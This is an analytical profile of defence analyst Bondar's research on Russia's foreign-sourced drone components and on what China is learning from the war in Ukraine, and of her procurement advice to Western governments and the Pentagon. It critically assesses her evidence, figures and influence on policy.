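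Bondar's finding can be true even if Russia's drones depend on China, as is commonly thought, because she left out motors, batteries, engines and airframes. Mike Monnik, head of the drone security firm DroneSec, told reporters that Russia was "critically dependent" on Chinese components, according to Meduza. The V2U has Chinese motors and batteries, and its Nvidia module sits on a Chinese circuit board. One of the two Geran factories uses Chinese copies of a German engine. Ha (2026) reported in *China & Taiwan Update, September 15, 2026* that a Chinese state-owned firm had supplied materials for Russian attack drones in violation of sanctions.

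Bondar also counted parts by where the manufacturer is headquartered, regardless of who sold them to Russia. She writes that China has been the main channel through which Western chips reach Russia since 2022. A Russian drone can therefore contain both Chinese parts and an American chip that arrived through China.

The count is a poor guide to how much AI Russian drones use. The database covers only what Ukrainians recovered and catalogued. Bondar included every processor that could in theory run AI, and counted a cheap control chip the same as an Nvidia computer. Swiss companies made almost 23% of the processors, probably because STMicroelectronics, which makes large numbers of simple control chips, has its headquarters in Geneva. But the figures show that Russia's "sovereign" drone industry, as she calls it in her title, still relies heavily on foreign electronics.

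### What China is learning

Bondar considers China Russia's most important foreign partner in AI, but not an unconditional one. The two governments said in 2024 that they had discussed the military use of AI. But China has repeatedly stressed the need for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russia wants as few restrictions as possible.

In October 2026 Lee and Bondar looked at what China was learning from the war for its own purposes. They describe it as a laboratory for the Chinese military, and trace how lessons pass from analysts into training, procurement, equipment and the organisation of its forces. They used more than 90 Chinese sources published between July 2022 and August 2026, according to a summary by the Ukrainian defence website Militarnyi, *CSIS: China Is Adapting Its Military for Future Warfare* (2026). Chinese experts described new tactics within four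 months, but the military took at least a year to build them into its doctrine and practice.

China can hold exercises sooner. Four and a half months after Operation Spider's Web, Chinese forces practised defending against a similar infiltration. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. Published sources show only when somebody wrote openly about a tactic, so Chinese intelligence may have known of it earlier.

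Militarnyi adds that China studies the war mainly as a potential target, with particular interest in Ukraine's naval drones and its strikes on air bases. In March 2025, China Brief's *Autonomous Battlefield* described a more offensive use of drones. In simulations of a war over Taiwan, the Chinese military relied heavily on them to prepare for airdrops supporting an amphibious invasion. These accounts are compatible, since an invasion fleet would be a target for naval drones.

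Lee and Bondar see China's lack of combat experience and its rigid, centralised command as the main obstacles. Contributors to the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, also saw a problem with command. They argued in November that drone warfare was too fast for China's chain of command and pointed to Ukraine's Delta, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). American analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let officers make decisions for themselves.

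## What does she advise Western governments to do?

In 2023 Bondar advised Western governments to help Ukraine's arms industry, and by 2025 she was also advising them to learn from it. She wants the United States to buy drones quickly from commercial firms, let soldiers choose the drones they use, and connect buyers, makers and users through shared software. She makes a good case for changing how armies buy drones, but a richer army at peace probably can't match Ukraine's speed, which comes partly from being at war. Her advice has attracted attention in Washington, though there is little evidence that it has changed policy.

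### Helping Ukraine's arms makers

In *Arsenal of Democracy* (2023), Bondar proposed that the United States and Europe put part of their aid into a fund for joint ventures, companies that Western and Ukrainian arms makers would own together. The ventures would build their factories in nearby NATO countries, under EU law, and move to Ukraine when it was safer and its courts more reliable. She cited as a precedent American aid to Israel, part of which was set aside for Israel's own arms production.

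Western defence companies told her they feared Russian strikes, corruption and the theft of their designs. Ukraine's state arms conglomerate was also a poor partner. In 2020, 83 of its 137 enterprises were financially unstable and another 15 were bankrupt. The conglomerate had itself moved some production to NATO countries.

A few such ventures now exist. At a December 2025 briefing where Bondar also spoke, Sophia Besch of the Carnegie Endowment said that Denmark had helped a Ukrainian maker of rocket and drone fuel set up there (Helsinki Commission transcript, *From Production to Procurement*, 2026). Besch thought joint production on NATO soil might be the easiest kind of cooperation to expand. But the KSE Institute's *Barriers to Defense Investment* (2026), based on 14 interviews, found that few Ukrainian firms had joined ventures abroad. The biggest barrier was Ukraine's de facto ban on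 arms exports, which Bondar had not discussed because her focus was on what worried Western investors.

In 2023 she also told Western companies that their main partner would be the Ukrainian state, because Ukraine's private firms were small and mostly copied existing technology. In 2025 she presented those private firms as a model for the Pentagon.

In her 2024 report on Ukraine's military AI, Bondar made four smaller proposals. She wanted the United States to help Ukraine write an AI strategy, gather feedback on American drones used there, include computing power in foreign aid, and train entrepreneurs.

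### Buying drones as Ukraine does

Bondar gives her fullest advice to the Pentagon in *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, which CSIS published in July 2025. She argues that an army can use one purchasing system to buy tanks, aircraft and missiles slowly and under close supervision, and another to buy drones and software from commercial firms as soon as the products work. She based the report on more than 50 interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, and with American officers, companies and investors.

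In Ukraine's second system, soldiers describe a problem and companies build a prototype at their own expense. Soldiers help test it, including against real jamming, and the Ministry of Defence adds successful products to an approved list. Almost 700 military units can buy from the list with their own budgets. Bondar writes that the average time to acquire a new weapon fell from about 11 years to 18 months, and to as little as six months for small expendable systems. That comparison probably exaggerates the gain, since heavy weapons take longer to develop than drones. The newer figure may also leave out the time companies spend on their prototypes.

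By her count, Ukraine set aside about 165 billion hryvnias (roughly $4 billion) for drones and other commercial technology in 2025, nearly a third of its spending on weapons. She says the share approaches half when money from local budgets and volunteers is included, but her own figures don't support this. Local budgets and volunteers would have to supply well over another 100 billion hryvnias, and she lists only 16 billion from local authorities in 2023 and 27 billion in direct state transfers to units.

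In one report, Bondar recommends ten next steps to the Pentagon, most of them about money and testing. The US budgets separately for defence research, purchases and upkeep. She wants a single drone budget to cover all three, with units able to spend some of it themselves. Elsewhere in the report, she suggests replacing technical requirements, which can run to hundreds of pages, with a description of the problem in no more than three pages.

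She also wants the Pentagon to judge drones by the cost of completing a mission. By this measure, a $500 drone that succeeds one time in five costs $2,500 per mission, which is still cheaper than a $5,000 drone that never fails. (This leaves out the crew's time and the cost of a delay.)

Companies often wait six months to a year for access to American test ranges, where restrictions on jamming make trials unrealistic. Bondar suggests changing the rules or testing in Ukraine. She also recommends training AI on the terrain and enemy equipment it will encounter, and setting up permanent units in each military service to test new products with the people who will use them.

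Some of her best evidence comes from the United States. A US Navy technology office told CSIS that an online ticketing system had cut the time it needed to define a requirement from three years to three months. The office was reporting its own success, but the example suggests that a military can reduce paperwork without being at war.

Bondar advised dropping some security requirements during early tests, including checks on where components come from, because firms with fewer than ten employees struggle to meet them. This conflicts with current US policy. A year later, in late July 2026, the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program issued guidance requiring military drones to be made with American parts, according to the Vandenberg Coalition (2026).

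### From improvisation to scale

CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*, from October 2025, describes problems that Ukraine's system had created. Bondar wrote that units were buying so many different drones that the ministry no longer knew what its forces were using or how well it worked. The public version of the government's marketplace alone offered more than 550 types of unmanned systems, and many could not share data with Delta. Manufacturers struggled to finance large factories because they couldn't predict demand. Units often bought from firms they already knew.

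When the ministry bought centrally, it could order in bulk at good prices, but deliveries took months and soldiers' complaints rarely reached the manufacturer.

The ministry's answer is DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace meant to combine the two. Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency first signs an open contract with a manufacturer, which sets a maximum quantity but doesn't commit the agency to buying it. The product then appears in a catalogue from which units order what they need. The agency turns each order into a binding agreement, the manufacturer delivers straight to the unit, and the agency pays once the unit accepts the goods. Soldiers keep their choice of weapon, while the ministry can see demand across the whole force and combine small orders into contracts large enough for a manufacturer to expand.

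A second system, Army+, is a phone app with more than 800,000 authorised users. It handles requests such as those for leave and transfers, replacing paper requests that had reached almost 20 million a year. The ministry also uses the app to survey soldiers, and added an online course after they asked for drone training. It planned to let soldiers report faulty drones directly to the maker through Army+.

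Bondar's four lessons for other armies are to treat digital administration as part of fighting power, to collect soldiers' feedback systematically, to have the state provide shared systems for buyers and makers, and not to mistake improvisation for reform. The last lesson is an important correction to her July report, in which she praised "radical decentralization" and said much less about its drawbacks.

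Her evidence that the new system works is thin. All of it comes from interviews with the armed forces, the ministry and its procurement agency about their own project. The marketplace was a pilot with 12 brigades and 1 billion hryvnias, less than 1% of the commercial budget she had counted in July. She says in the body of the report that the feedback feature did not yet exist, but writes in the conclusion that feedback loops "are now embedded in Army+."

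CSIS says that no sponsor directly paid for the July and October reports. Bondar wrote a related paper, *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* (2025), as a guest contributor to a Dutch think tank's project on NATO's digital capabilities. Microsoft, her former employer, helped to fund the research.

### Her testimony in Congress

On 10 December 2025 Bondar spoke at a briefing held by the Helsinki Commission, a US government body made up mainly of members of Congress that monitors security and human rights in Europe. A policy fellow on the commission's staff led the briefing, which lasted just over an hour, and the transcript records no questions from members of Congress, although CSIS lists the event as congressional testimony.

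She argued for the "Danish model," in which a foreign government pays Ukrainian companies to make weapons for Ukraine's forces. In early 2024, she said, Ukraine could afford only $6 billion of weapons, although its factories could make closer to $20 billion. Under the Danish model, Ukraine's general staff says what it needs and the Ministry of Defence proposes suppliers. The partner government inspects their factories, and Denmark checks every batch delivered. Major General Karsten Jensen, Denmark's defence attaché, said that the first order, for 18 artillery pieces, was placed in July 2024 and that all 18 were ready for battle that September.

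Bondar said spending through the Danish model and its variants grew from about $400 million in 2024 to $6 billion in 2025. Her 2024 figure may be too low, because Jensen gave about 627 million for the Danish scheme alone that year, though he didn't name the currency. Bondar called the model a sustainable foundation for European security. Besch also praised it but warned that it was still a wartime emergency measure that could end abruptly.

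When the commission's fellow asked how foreign schemes fit with Ukraine's own purchasing, Bondar said that five or six versions now created a lot of paperwork, and that the Ukrainian government wanted to standardise them and run more of them through its procurement agency. Asked how to keep weapons safe and officials accountable when technology changes quickly, she advised governments to accept more risk and skip unnecessary stages of testing. She also said that America should finance or jointly develop weapons with Ukrainian firms and train with Ukrainian troops.

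Another member of the commission's staff asked what would happen if the United States abandoned Ukraine. Bondar said that Ukraine made 96% of its own drones but could not replace advanced American air defences or the foreign intelligence it needed for strikes deep inside Russia.

### A national programme for autonomy

Bondar's advice grew more ambitious in her April 2026 report on Russia's drones, in which she urged the United States to treat autonomy as a "national systems project" involving the whole government. Schools and commercial drone academies would train more operators and technicians. The Pentagon would work with the civilian agencies that control airspace and radio frequencies to create test areas with heavy jamming and no GPS. The government would also help companies sell to both civilian and military customers, which would give them steadier income and more data for their AI.

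The test areas are the most practical of these proposals, since they address a specific problem she had found in 2025. The broader plan is harder to justify from Russia's experience. In her case studies, she credits volunteers and commercial firms with much of Russia's progress, and many of the national targets she cites are for 2030, so nobody yet knows whether Russia will meet them.

In a CSIS brief that June, Bondar and Matt Mande proposed common software to direct drones from every service and manufacturer. They argued that the military should own the software and have private companies build it. They also wanted soldiers to use it in training from the start and evaluators to study where its AI fails. They suggested giving the job to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body established in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. Its budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion.

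They criticised the Pentagon for starting with grand plans and trying to connect old equipment first. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* likewise contrasts this approach with Delta, which began as one useful map and grew. To argue for urgency, Bondar and Mande write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems," but earlier in the same brief they say that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest. Training exercises with autonomous drones would be sensible in either case, but the earlier statement makes the race look less urgent.

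### Do Ukraine's lessons transfer?

Bondar told the Helsinki Commission that the United States should study the patterns seen in Ukraine because they would matter "in every conflict, in every theater." Besch, who spoke next, agreed with much of this but said not every European practice would transfer, because Europeans are preparing to fight Russia while the United States has to prepare for a wider range of wars.

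Distance is the clearest problem. Bondar puts the range of an FPV drone at five to fifteen kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre* tests each lesson against conditions such as distance, terrain, vegetation and weather, but still concludes that almost any Pacific conflict could benefit from Ukraine's experience if armies learn the right lessons.

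Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, drawing on the American defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, argues that drones can dominate close combat along a static front but only supplement other weapons when armies are moving quickly. O'Hanlon considers Korea the most likely place for a war resembling Ukraine's.

On the other side, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to the trouble Iran's drones have caused American and Gulf forces. This is good evidence that cheap drones matter outside Ukraine and that rich armies need defences against them, but it doesn't show that those armies should buy short-range FPV drones on Ukraine's scale.

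Bondar has partly answered these objections. In July 2025 she called Ukraine "not a one-to-one template," and she would still buy ships, fighter jets and missile defence through the traditional purchasing system. Her advice is mostly about how to buy and improve weapons, so it could apply even where FPV drones are of little use. Breaking Defense's *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine’s drone war* (2026) similarly recommends copying Ukraine's ability to adapt.

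But the war also makes that adaptation possible. Ukraine can skip stages of testing because combat quickly exposes a bad drone, and companies will pay for their own prototypes because an army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month may buy them. American start-ups have neither advantage. Better test ranges would help make up for the lack of combat testing. The Cipher Brief quotes a Ukrainian regimental commander who says Western drones fail "the second they encounter Russian jamming," which supports Bondar's demand for realistic trials. The article's author doubts, however, that Ukraine is a straightforward blueprint. Getting American companies to fund their own prototypes would take large, regular orders in peacetime, for drones that might be out of date before anyone used them.

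Chinese parts are the most serious difficulty. An audience member at the December briefing asked how to avoid building drones that Beijing could switch off. Bondar replied that there was "no silver bullet" and that both Russia and Ukraine got components from China. Answering a later question, she said that almost all small Ukrainian drones had Chinese cameras. Ukraine can buy such parts because it isn't fighting China, but the United States might be. Replacing the parts would also raise the price of drones whose main attraction is their low price.

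Bondar tentatively suggested following Russia, which picks a few manufacturers as national champions and puts its resources behind them, though she said this might not be the best idea. The suggestion conflicts with her July report, in which she wanted many small firms to compete. Russia's success in mass production is a reason to doubt that decentralisation is always better, and Bondar told the commission that Russia was better at scale.

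### Attention and influence

Journalists also ask Bondar about subjects beyond AI. CSIS's list of her press appearances includes a Washington Post article of 13 October 2025 on Chinese factories behind Russia's drones and a France 24 report of 14 November on ground robots. Her tone has changed as the technology has spread. In 2025 she told Nover that the press was exaggerating the role of AI. By summer 2026 she was warning that Western militaries had to catch up fast or be left behind, according to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, an article about Delta. She said that the faster a military's "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, the more likely it is to win.

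The US Air Force hosts her 2024 report because General David Allvin, then its chief of staff, chose it for his reading list in January 2025. In the U.S. Air Force's *CSAF Leadership Library* (2025), he recommended it for its lessons on developing and adopting AI. The list has also included another think tank's report on drones in Ukraine, "Evolution not Revolution," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CSAF Wants Airmen to Read Up on Drone Warfare*. Allvin's recommendation didn't commit the Air Force to her proposals.

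Other specialists use her work. The New Europe Center (2025), a Ukrainian think tank, cited her for the number of drones Ukraine built in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) brought her June brief to military readers.

Her July 2025 report shares its title with a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The memo treated small drones as consumables and gave colonel-level officers more authority over them (KSE Institute, 2025), and both ideas fit well with her advice. But the report was not the source of the policy, because Hegseth announced the initiative on 10 July (Bitterman, Annett and Giordano, *Expendable Drones*, 2025), eight days before her report came out. She could have influenced the memo through earlier work or private briefings, but there is no public evidence that she did.

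Her proposal to widen the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is a better test of her influence. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive that contains the definition. If the new definition covered software that selects targets, and officials cited her brief or consulted her, that would be evidence that she influenced the change.
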